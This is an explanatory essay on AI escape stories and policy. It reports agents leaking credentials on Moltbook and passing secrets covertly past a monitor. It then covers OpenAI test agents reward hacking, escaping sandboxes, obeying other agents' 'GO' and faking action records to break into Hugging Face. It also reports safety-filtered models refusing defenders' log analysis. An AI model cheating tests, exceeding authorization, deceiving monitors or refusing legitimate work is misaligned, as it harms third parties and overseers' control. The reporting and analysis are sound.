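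In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) found that agents had also revealed passwords and the recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets in public posts. *Got a Secret?* (2026), which reviews several studies of the site, concludes that ordinary persuasion worked far better on agents than hidden commands did, and that agents resisted risky instructions only some of the time. Brach and colleagues mention earlier research in which posts about "liberation" served to get agents past their safety rules, so a person trying to hijack agents might have written a manifesto that looked like a machine's plot.

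10a Labs said of the agents, "The risk is that they are designed to be trusting." The viral story about Moltbook was wrong about who posed the threat and how, so it suggested the wrong remedy. Banning agents from using encryption would not have protected any passwords. Owners needed to replace their exposed keys and limit what an agent may do after reading a stranger's text. The Facebook story had no comparable danger behind it, but there too the public heard much more about bots supposedly plotting in gibberish than about a bot that misled people in good English.

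### When people can't follow the messages

Stewart, who had debunked the screenshots, still told The Verge in *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* that "AI scheming is a real thing that we should care about". Communication that people can't follow is a serious part of that concern, because people supervise groups of agents partly by reading their messages and are unlikely to catch an error or a leak in messages that make no sense. Gizmodo made fun of the 2017 panic but conceded that such a system would be hard to debug.

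The drift from English was not a fluke either. In 2017 Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel of OpenAI published an experiment in which agents developed a simple language because their training rewarded cooperation. Ryan Lowe, a research intern there, told The Register that this was "a very general phenomenon" and "nothing to be concerned about", since the tasks were so limited and the signals so simple. His assurance was reasonable at the time, like the assurance that reading an email could not infect a computer, but both depended on conditions that could change. Lewis assured Snopes that AI systems always pursue the goals people give them, which is less comforting because the drone in Hamilton's story did that too.

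Kahn expected private codes to become more likely if future agents keep learning while they work together, and he was reassured that Moltbook's models were fixed. *Despite Instructions* (2026) weakens that argument. In its experiments, agents with fixed models learned to communicate covertly through repeated exchanges, although nobody had given them a code. Several pairs passed on a confidential security finding despite an instruction not to disclose it and a monitor that read every message. The senders conveyed it through the incident updates they were writing as part of their job, and experience with a particular sender helped the receiver extract it. This was an experiment, and only some pairs succeeded, but agents have found unexpected channels elsewhere. In September 2026, some were discovered exchanging test answers on an abandoned wiki.

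The Facebook bots' drift was easy to spot because "to me to me to me" is not normal English. A supervisor who expects a secret language to look like that could miss a leak in an ordinary incident update.

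## The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, whose site hosts AI models and datasets for training and testing them. Both companies and a team of outside researchers have published detailed accounts, so anyone can check popular versions of the story against them. No comparable accounts exist for the stories about the printer virus or about Mythos and the classified systems.

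On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's network over a weekend and taken internal data, passwords and digital keys. The company had informed law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken in while taking a test of hacking ability.

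### A hacking test with reduced safeguards

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark, or standard set of tasks, for measuring what models can do. Each task specifies a flaw in a program, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, that proves it got in. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous security work. The agents ran in sandboxes, which are sealed-off virtual computers. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents could install software from an internal server that they all shared.

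Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that month with its safeguards on. The other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI first called it a "pre-release model", then said a week later that it had never intended to release the model. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI attributes most of the attack to this model. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a study for the AI safety research organizations METR and Redwood Research, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that it powered about 95 percent of the agents involved.

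The agents escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face by exploiting software flaws, several of them previously unknown. They also used credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, much as the program in the invented incident used a password from a shared folder.

### What the agents reached

*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between early on July 9 and the afternoon of July 13. The first of these actions were on other companies' systems. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the forum user skybrian quotes another passage, which gives the time inside Hugging Face's own systems as roughly two and a half days.

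According to OpenAI's report, an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face server on July 11. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to several server clusters. They ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for cloud accounts and for the company's internal messaging platform. They also copied some private data into public datasets. On July 13 an agent altered a private repository and proposed the change for adoption, but the change never reached a live product.

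Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models, datasets or apps on its site, and confirmed that its published software was clean. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or a related benchmark, CyberGym. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

The agents also used four accounts at other services. One early report of this wrongly said they had gotten into the systems of Modal, a cloud company, when they had only taken over an unsecured application that one of Modal's customers was running there. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face amended its timeline to make this clear.

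Hugging Face's own AI tools helped detect the intrusion, and its staff then asked commercial models to analyze the attack logs. Those models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of the work because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run.

### How OpenAI missed it

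OpenAI's own report shows that its staff had seen parts of the problem for weeks:

- In late May, a team noticed an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on the shared server. It also noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the server as a message board, and the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
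- On July 4, the agents' traffic knocked out the server. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests on July 7. By the following evening the agents had a new message board.
- On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
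- On July 19, another alarm led OpenAI to agents that were breaking into its own research network.
- On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned the company, which had already replaced two of them while responding to its own attack. This is how the two companies discovered that they were investigating the same incident.

The July 21 statement said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity "internally". The alarm on July 19 was internal, but by then Hugging Face had already stopped the attack and announced it. A reader of the statement could easily have thought that OpenAI detected the attack while it was still happening.

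OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have led to a faster response. The company already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, but had not applied them to these tests. When it later ran them on the records, it found they would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

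### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July, both companies gave the same explanation. Hugging Face believed that the agents had come to steal the test solutions so they would not have to solve the tasks, and OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. Wijk and colleagues later read the agents' messages and reasoning and came to a somewhat different conclusion. Their account runs roughly as follows:

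1. Many of the tasks were impossible, because the specified flaw could not be used to reach the flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198.
2. On July 8, an agent stuck on such a task left a request for help on the shared server. Other agents found it and replied. Out of tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 eventually joined in, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.
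3. Within hours, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task without solving it.
4. They had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained the flag. They therefore looked for ways to deceive the grader, and for that they needed to know how it worked.
5. Hugging Face seemed likely to hold records of earlier test runs, which might contain clues.

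OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag. The agents broke into Hugging Face to learn about a grader that did not exist, and in OpenAI's words, they "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score".

The original explanation was more incomplete than wrong. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other runs. The researchers had no time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI's August post still lists looking up solutions as a main cause. Whether they were after the grader or the solutions, the agents were cheating on a test, which is the reward hacking that Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone was supposed to illustrate.

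Unlike the drone's behavior, this has a documented history. OpenAI searched its training records and found an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score, which made similar behavior more likely. During one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more and more often.

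### What the agents wrote about it

The agents often described the attack in their reasoning as outside the task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote, referring to Hugging Face's systems. Another acknowledged this but continued because the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack took part.

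Some agents refused to join the attack or to take particular steps in it. OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and stayed out of it. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. A third had obtained a key that could shut down Hugging Face's servers. It decided not to use the key for that, but kept exploring the company's network. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one did.

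Agents also tampered with the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked entries. The fakes the researchers found were small tests, and the agents said their purpose was to fool the automated grader. Scans for attempts to deceive people found very little, but a well-made fake would be hard to detect.

A model's written reasoning may not fully explain its actions. These agents' reasoning is more believable than it might be in other cases, because they put great effort into faking the record of their actions but showed little sign of disguising their reasoning.

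The outside investigation also had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. This was too much for anyone to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for most of the analysis. They could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove unpublished information from their report. In a footnote, they say they worried that companies might stop inviting outsiders to investigate, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

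Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had asked reviewers to look only at the events of July 7 to 13. Their review excluded the training that encouraged the behavior and the later break-in at OpenAI itself, so the public has only OpenAI's account of both.

### Other escapes in 2026

Several other reports appeared around the same time, and people soon told them together as one story:

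- The day before it admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model that escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).
- Anthropic's disclosure of July 30 covered three break-ins at three organizations, as Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, notes.
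- In September, researchers reported that thousands of agents, which they believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test.

The wiki report prompted a search for more cases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes a group of volunteers who call themselves Swarmchasers and say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high school chemistry class. Most finds consist of a handful of posts. Much of the work has no independent confirmation, and the volunteers can seldom tell who was running the agents. OpenAI has acknowledged only the German wiki. The reports about the other sites are still rumors, though some may well prove true.

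Tuquero also mentions an AI assistant whose owner asked it to book a gym class in August. It booked classes weeks further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its owner had given it internet access, so it did not escape, but it too got its result by ignoring a limit.

### How people retold the attack

For five weeks after July 21, OpenAI released its findings in pieces. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way. People were asking, among other things, how the model had rationalized its behavior. Rumors usually form in such conditions, and many people already had an explanation. Under Hugging Face's first disclosure, one reader called the attack "literally the plot of terminator 2". Another corrected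 this to *Terminator 3*, in which nobody can switch Skynet off.

Professional journalists were more careful, but small changes in wording still altered the story. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, attributed the word "rogue" to OpenAI, whose statement does not contain it. The Irish Times, in a photo caption for *AI apes fiction as OpenAI and Anthropic models go rogue* (2026), wrote that the models "had escaped into the wider web", which sounds as though they had moved there. Rebecca Gordon's phrase "of their own volition" left out the test that had prompted the models' actions.

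Forlini mistakenly reassured readers that the AI didn't know it was hacking and was just completing a task. This was a reasonable guess in July, but the agents' reasoning, which Wijk and colleagues published a month later, contradicts it.

The table sets the main claims, including some that the *Terminator* comparisons only imply, beside the record.

| Claim | Verdict | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
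| The sandbox failed to hold the agents | Supported | Agents reached the internet in May and again in July |
| Outsiders suffered harm | Supported | Hugging Face lost private data and credentials and had to rebuild servers |
| The AI "went rogue" | Partly supported | Agents broke the rules of their task, and many noted this in their reasoning, but no account describes a revolt against people |
| It "escaped into the internet" | Partly supported | Agents acted on outside computers, while the models went on running at OpenAI |
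| It "acted on its own goals" | Partly supported | The aim of passing came from the test, but no person told the agents to help one another |
| It was stealing the answers | Partly supported | Many agents looked for solutions, but more of them mainly wanted information about the grader |
| It didn't know it was hacking | Unsupported | Agents often described the attack as unauthorized |
| It was trying to survive | Unsupported | Some agents gave up their own runs to help others |
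| It "could not be stopped" | Unsupported | Hugging Face locked the agents out, and OpenAI later ended the tests and shut down the research model |

The popular version of the story is right that containment failed and that people outside OpenAI suffered the consequences. Someone who knew only the *Terminator* comparison would have understood this better than someone who dismissed the incident as a film plot.

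The escaped-AI story is wrong about self-preservation in this case. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer or used up its computing allowance, so a program trying to survive would have guarded that allowance. Some agents instead volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash their own run or make them fail, because the result might help the others. One agent authorized such an experiment on the condition that the volunteer accepted "permadeath". An agent with a large allowance left objected that it would be throwing away its chance, and gave in after others urged it to go ahead. But what it stood to lose was a passing score. None of the published accounts describes a model copying itself to another company's computers.

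People were also able to stop the agents, contrary to the claim that nobody could, though it took more than switching off a machine. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended those runs but do not know what it was. Hugging Face therefore faced a much smaller group when it locked the attackers out the next day. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys that the earlier ones had left behind and used them to regain administrator control of the shared server. To end the activity, OpenAI blocked the test, deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and began rebuilding the affected systems. On July 25, it stopped all use of the research model.

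### Ordinary automation or a warning

Some experts saw the agent's behavior as ordinary for a computer program. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Tuquero that it was essentially no different from losing to a chess program, "just a program pursuing its objectives". Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University said agents can go "rogue" for various reasons, but "sentience is not one of them". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, was struck by how cautious the agent had been. Whenever it sent the company's cloud service a command that would have destroyed something, it used a setting that only simulates the result. Most of its 17,600 actions failed.

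This reading is right about the motive, and it doesn't require the agents to have wanted freedom. But the agents had been told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would count as a failure, and they still used forbidden means to pursue a passing score. A chess program doesn't break the rules to win, and it can't reach anything beyond the chessboard. Russell did not mean the comparison as reassurance. He also said that agents are becoming more capable of pursuing their objectives and are causing more harm as a result.

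Others saw the attack as a warning. Ruwitch (2026) reported in *Recent AI 'escapes' are a warning* that some experts consider such systems fundamentally unpredictable. Thomas Larsen, who helped write the wiki report and the well-known forecast *AI 2027*, told Axios that he and his colleagues had not expected such flagrant misbehavior so early. OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot".

The best evidence for this view is how the agents behaved as a group. OpenAI had intended them to work alone, but they divided up the work, gave each other orders and adopted each other's aims. One agent wrote that it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission and went ahead, although the second had no authority to give it.

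Calling the attack "unpredictable" is still too generous to OpenAI. Somebody could have foreseen that hundreds of agents would attack something, even if nobody foresaw that the target would be Hugging Face. Reward hacking is an old problem, which the company's own post illustrates with a boat-racing program from about a decade ago. Before the attack became public, the UK AI Security Institute had found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were getting better at long, complicated hacking operations. OpenAI's staff had also seen agents exchange messages, reach the internet and take over a server.

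OpenAI argues that the attack resulted from a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that led other agents astray. It found that agents became more than a hundred times less likely to break into other systems when it added the instructions and software that surround its public products. An effect that large is a good reason not to assume that ordinary chatbots are doing the same thing. But OpenAI ran the experiment itself, on its own models, and other people can run capable agents without those protections. The combination was also not so rare inside OpenAI, since agents had already responded to blocked tasks in May by leaving each other notes and trying to get online.

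Schneier, a security expert, compared the attack to the Morris worm, which he called "also an experiment that escaped the lab", and asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI. In both cases, the harm went well beyond what the makers had planned, and badly protected passwords contributed to it. But Morris released his worm onto other people's computers on purpose, whereas OpenAI had tried to contain its agents, which is why Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called the attack "accidental". A reader of Schneier's blog thought that OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness, and that the law used against Morris fits recklessness poorly.

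People who disagree about the word "rogue" can still agree on most of the remedies. OpenAI says it is training its models to stop and report when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from agents without the authority to give them. It has tightened its sandboxes and now requires monitors to read the reasoning of its more capable models in every test that involves tools. When the most serious alarms go off, responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On June 27, responders had correctly identified the cause of an alarm and let the run continue.

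## From film and headline to law

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill that would require AI companies to be able to switch off their most powerful systems. News reports presented the bill as a reaction to the attack. Reporters had told similar stories about two presidents, who supposedly acted on computer security and AI after watching films.

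A story can shape a policy only if the people writing the policy hear the story first. That timing alone doesn't prove influence, because a president who sees a film in summer and signs an order in autumn might have signed it anyway. Stronger evidence would be a record of someone acting because of the story, or a provision that resembles the plot and has no other obvious source.

### Reagan's question about *WarGames*

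In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for unreleased computer games dials into a computer at NORAD and starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war. The military has put this computer in charge of its missiles, and it tries to launch them to win the game.

President Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames* at Camp David on June 4, 1983, according to The War Zone. The Loop's *An oral history of how the movie ‘Wargames’ inspired Ronald Reagan* (2020) recounts that four days later he described the plot to cabinet members and members of Congress, while the defense experts present tried not to smirk. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Kaplan (2016), a journalist who wrote a history of cyberwar, reports that Vessey returned a week later and told him the problem was "much worse than you think". Memos and studies followed,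 and fifteen months after asking the question, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on protecting the government's telecommunications and computers.

Kaplan's account is fairly good evidence of influence because it traces named people and dated events from the question to the directive. But nearly every version of the story comes from him. The Loop quotes MEL Magazine, which quotes Kaplan's book, and The War Zone and West Point's Modern War Institute also tell the story as he does, so they amount to one source. His account also can't show what would have happened without the film. In 1977 President Carter had signed a directive on protecting telecommunications, which NSDD-145 later replaced, so the government was already working on part of the problem.

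Experts had been warning about the rest for years before the film brought it to the president's attention. In 1967 Willis Ware, an engineer at the research institute RAND, wrote that computers shared by many distant users could not reliably protect secrets. /Film's *Why Ronald Reagan Was Terrified Of A Beloved '80s Movie* notes that he had worried about this for over a decade before the film's release. The screenwriters also consulted him, and a forum discussion, *Let's play Global Thermonuclear War* (2016), partly credits him for the movie's accuracy.

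Reagan's "something like this" could have meant either of the film's two dangers, a break-in or a computer that starts a war. Kaplan thinks he meant the break-in, and the officials who answered him apparently understood him the same way. The directive dealt with protecting computers and communications and did not address how much authority to give a machine.

In Congress, the film drew particular attention to teenage hackers. A House subcommittee played a clip from it at a September 1983 hearing, where Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old from Milwaukee, testified. His group, the 414s, had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. In its 1984 report on the first federal computer crime law, the House Judiciary Committee called the film "a realistic representation" of how a personal computer could dial into other machines. Congress expanded that law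 in 1986, and prosecutors later used it to convict Robert Morris.

Lawmakers used *WarGames* as an illustration, but they might have acted without it. The 414s gave them a real case that same summer, and Senator Abraham Ribicoff had proposed a federal computer crime law in 1977.

On balance the film probably improved policy, because the weakness was real and the president had not been paying attention to it. But its hero, a curious teenager, was a poor guide to who would exploit that weakness, since a foreign intelligence service could do more harm. NSDD-145 also gave the NSA a leading role in protecting computers outside the military, which alarmed members of Congress. In 1987 Congress passed the law that Garfinkel later defended, which left civilian standards to a civilian agency. The plot of *WarGames* did not call for putting the NSA in charge, so if that was a mistake, the officials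 were responsible for it.

### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

The villain of *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, released in July 2023, is a conscious AI called the Entity that has escaped its makers. It sinks a submarine in the opening minutes and later imitates a hero's voice to mislead his friends. Governments compete to capture it and use it as a weapon.

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. An Associated Press report that day, carried by Fortune (2023), said he had watched the film one weekend at Camp David with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". The remark implies that Biden was concerned before he saw the film, and it doesn't mention the order.

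Other articles left out the word "already". Two days later Fortune wrote that the Entity had "helped inspire Biden to sign an executive order". In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Made President Joe Biden Afraid of AI*, an entertainment site dropped "helped" and wrote that he "was inspired to issue such an order" after watching. The A.V. Club's headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission*, presented the film as the start of his interest, although the article mentioned his many meetings on the subject.

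The White House's meetings on AI are the main reason to doubt the story. According to the same report in Fortune, Biden's science advisers devoted two meetings to AI, his cabinet discussed it at two more, and he questioned technology executives and advocates at several gatherings. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Reed, describes him in the spring of 2023, before the film came out, wondering whether people were alarmed enough and inviting three experts to the White House. On July 21, nine days after the film opened in the United States, the White House announced that seven AI companies had agreed to voluntary safety commitments. Officials must have begun negotiating these before the film opened.

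The order also doesn't look much like the film, because it addresses many concerns that aren't in the plot. The Markup (2023) described the order's aim as protecting Americans from misuses of AI such as privacy violations, fraud and cyberattacks, partly through testing standards from a government institute. The White House (2024) listed civil rights, consumers, workers and competition among the order's other concerns.

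The order's closest match to the film is in its definition of the very powerful models whose developers had to give the government their safety test results. It listed three examples of abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to count: helping people make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful automated cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The Entity does something like the third, but researchers had been discussing that danger for years, so the drafters didn't need a film to suggest it. Reed told the Associated Press that Biden had encountered real voice cloning and fake images of himself, so the order's measures on labeling AI-generated content need not have come from the film's imitated voice either.

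The film may have added to Biden's worry, and a worried president may push his staff harder, but Reed's remark doesn't support any stronger claim. No one has identified a sentence in the order that the film changed. Reagan's screening prompted him to ask a question, which was answered, but no account describes Biden asking for anything after his. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, complaining that it burdened AI companies.

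### A bill older than its example

The July 2026 bill is the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), sponsored in the US House of Representatives by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Rozen's *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) both noted that it came days after an OpenAI model had gone "rogue".

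The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes the attack on Hugging Face and the June export order that took two Anthropic models offline, and says the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents". The bill names neither incident. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a newsletter article, reported that the two representatives introduced the bill "naming the incident as an example", which is true of the press release but easy to misread as a description of the bill's text.

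According to the same article, the copy of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website is stamped 1:07 p.m. on July 13. Hugging Face announced the break-in three days later, and OpenAI learned only on July 20 that its own models were responsible. The attack therefore can't have inspired this text. It certainly helped publicize the bill and may have hurried its introduction, but no one has reported that the sponsors changed their schedule because of it.

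The export order is a better candidate, because it came a month before the draft. Lieu argued in an August opinion article, *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026), that Washington had "to improvise with a blunt trade instrument" that left no option between inaction and a shutdown "felt around the world". The bill's graduated measures, from slowing a system to shutting it down, look like an answer to that complaint. But the basic idea is older than either event. California's legislature passed a bill requiring a kill switch in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

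The phrase also came up in diplomacy. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) noted a Reuters report from the previous day that Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. Other countries feared that Washington could cut off AI systems they relied on, which is nearly the reverse of the danger in the escape stories.

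Writers used films both to explain the bill and to attack it. Yona opened *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident* with *The Terminator*, while Charles (2026) objected in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". In his own, less cinematic account, Lieu wrote that the model was not malicious and was "just trying to finish its homework", which he thought should worry people more. He drew three lessons from the attack: models are relentless, the sandbox failed, and someone could give a model bad intentions. All three are reasonable, but they don't include a claim that OpenAI lacked a way to turn its models off.

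### Would the bill have applied?

The bill has two tests for coverage. The computing power used to develop an AI system must cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer such technology to others and, with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

OpenAI earned far more than that in 2025, but not from the two models in the attack. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, came out in July 2026, and the other was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026). If "technology" means an individual model, neither would have brought OpenAI under the law, and every new model would be exempt in its first calendar year. The sponsors seem unlikely to have wanted that. If older models count, OpenAI is covered and would have to keep an off switch for any system expensive enough, including unreleased ones.

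Others read the bill more narrowly. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes covered systems as those offered to third parties, though the bill includes this condition in its definition of a company, not of a system. In CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu said the duty would begin "after you complete your model". The Department of Homeland Security could settle the question, since it would have to update both definitions by rule every year.

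**The off switch.** A covered company would have to be able to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. This duty applies at all times, including during tests. OpenAI would probably have met it, since the models ran on computers it controlled and it shut down the research model after the attack. It could have stopped the test after the June 27 alarm, but the staff on call let it continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's plan to centralize its incident response, described in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, addresses that failure more directly than the bill does.

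The bill would give a company 15 days to report a "covered incident" to the department, but only if the incident happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face began in a structured test, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that it was exempt. A decent counterargument is that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. As KQED put it, the models "were told to hack" but "not told to leave the building". But the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined, and the test was still running while the agents were on those servers. The wording probably exempts the attack, though a court could decide otherwise.

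Without the exemption, the attack would have to fit one of four descriptions.

| Covered incident | The July attack |
|---|---|
| The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down | No published account describes this |
| Unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in economic damage | Nobody died, and no one has reported losses of that size |
| The AI conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Arguable, because agents faked records to fool a grader they believed existed |
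| A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | Probable, because agents got around OpenAI's restrictions |

The last description does not clearly cover the attack, because OpenAI did intend the agents to pass the test, and they broke into Hugging Face to do so. A definition based on unintended goals fits a machine with goals of its own better than it fits reward hacking. Rozen paraphrased the definition as a risky *action* that the developer did not intend, which would cover the attack more clearly. The bill's examples also support applying the definition to the attack, since they include altering safety restrictions without permission and subverting a monitoring mechanism. OpenAI also conceded in its August post that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

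Even a clear duty to report might not have protected Hugging Face. If OpenAI had treated the June 27 alarm as a covered incident, its report would have been due on July 12, the day after the agents got into Hugging Face.

**The shutdown order.** The homeland security secretary could order a company to slow or stop a system after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company could appeal but would have to obey in the meantime or face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Lieu's article describes this as a power over models that pose "a catastrophic risk". The text is narrower, because the secretary must first determine that a covered incident "has occurred". In July, no official could have made that determination before Hugging Face had ended the attack on its own. An order would have helped investigators by requiring OpenAI to preserve the model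 and its activity records, but it would have come too late to save the agents' messages that OpenAI had already erased.

The secretary probably could not have used this power in the other incident the press release cites, in June, either. According to Roll Call, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, and a jailbreak alone fits none of the four descriptions. The bill would therefore give the government an orderly procedure for emergencies, but that procedure might not have covered either incident its sponsors used to promote it.

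One argument for the testing exemption is that companies deliberately try to make models misbehave in tests, and a company that had to report every bad result might test less. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn about a similar incentive to skip or weaken risk assessments. But Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, supported the bill by pointing to controlled tests in which models had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. The exemption would let companies keep such results to themselves. Congress could keep most of the exemption and still require a report whenever a test affects computers outside the test environment.

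The bill has a larger gap for people who fear a machine that nobody can switch off. Lieu told CNBC that it would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The maker of such a model can't recall the copies, so these models come closest to the popular story. Lieu called this "a difficult problem" and left it for later.

### Where the bill stands

In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted it to pass in the session between the November elections and the new Congress in January. If it doesn't, it expires and he will have to reintroduce it. He would then be in a stronger position, because House Democrats, who will hold the majority in the new Congress, elected him caucus chair on November 18.

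It also competes with the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, which would set federal rules on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. As introduced, the act would stop states from adding their own obligations in those areas. Trahan published a revised outline on November 19 that would let stricter state laws stand, but the sponsors had not yet released matching bill text. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which would cover more of what went wrong at OpenAI than a kill switch does.

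### Three meanings of loss of control

State law already applied to OpenAI in July. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. Loss of control counts only when it causes death or bodily injury, according to a California Assembly analysis. The law doesn't define "loss of control". Developers must also plan for "catastrophic risks", which include a model evading its developer's or user's control. Under the definition in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

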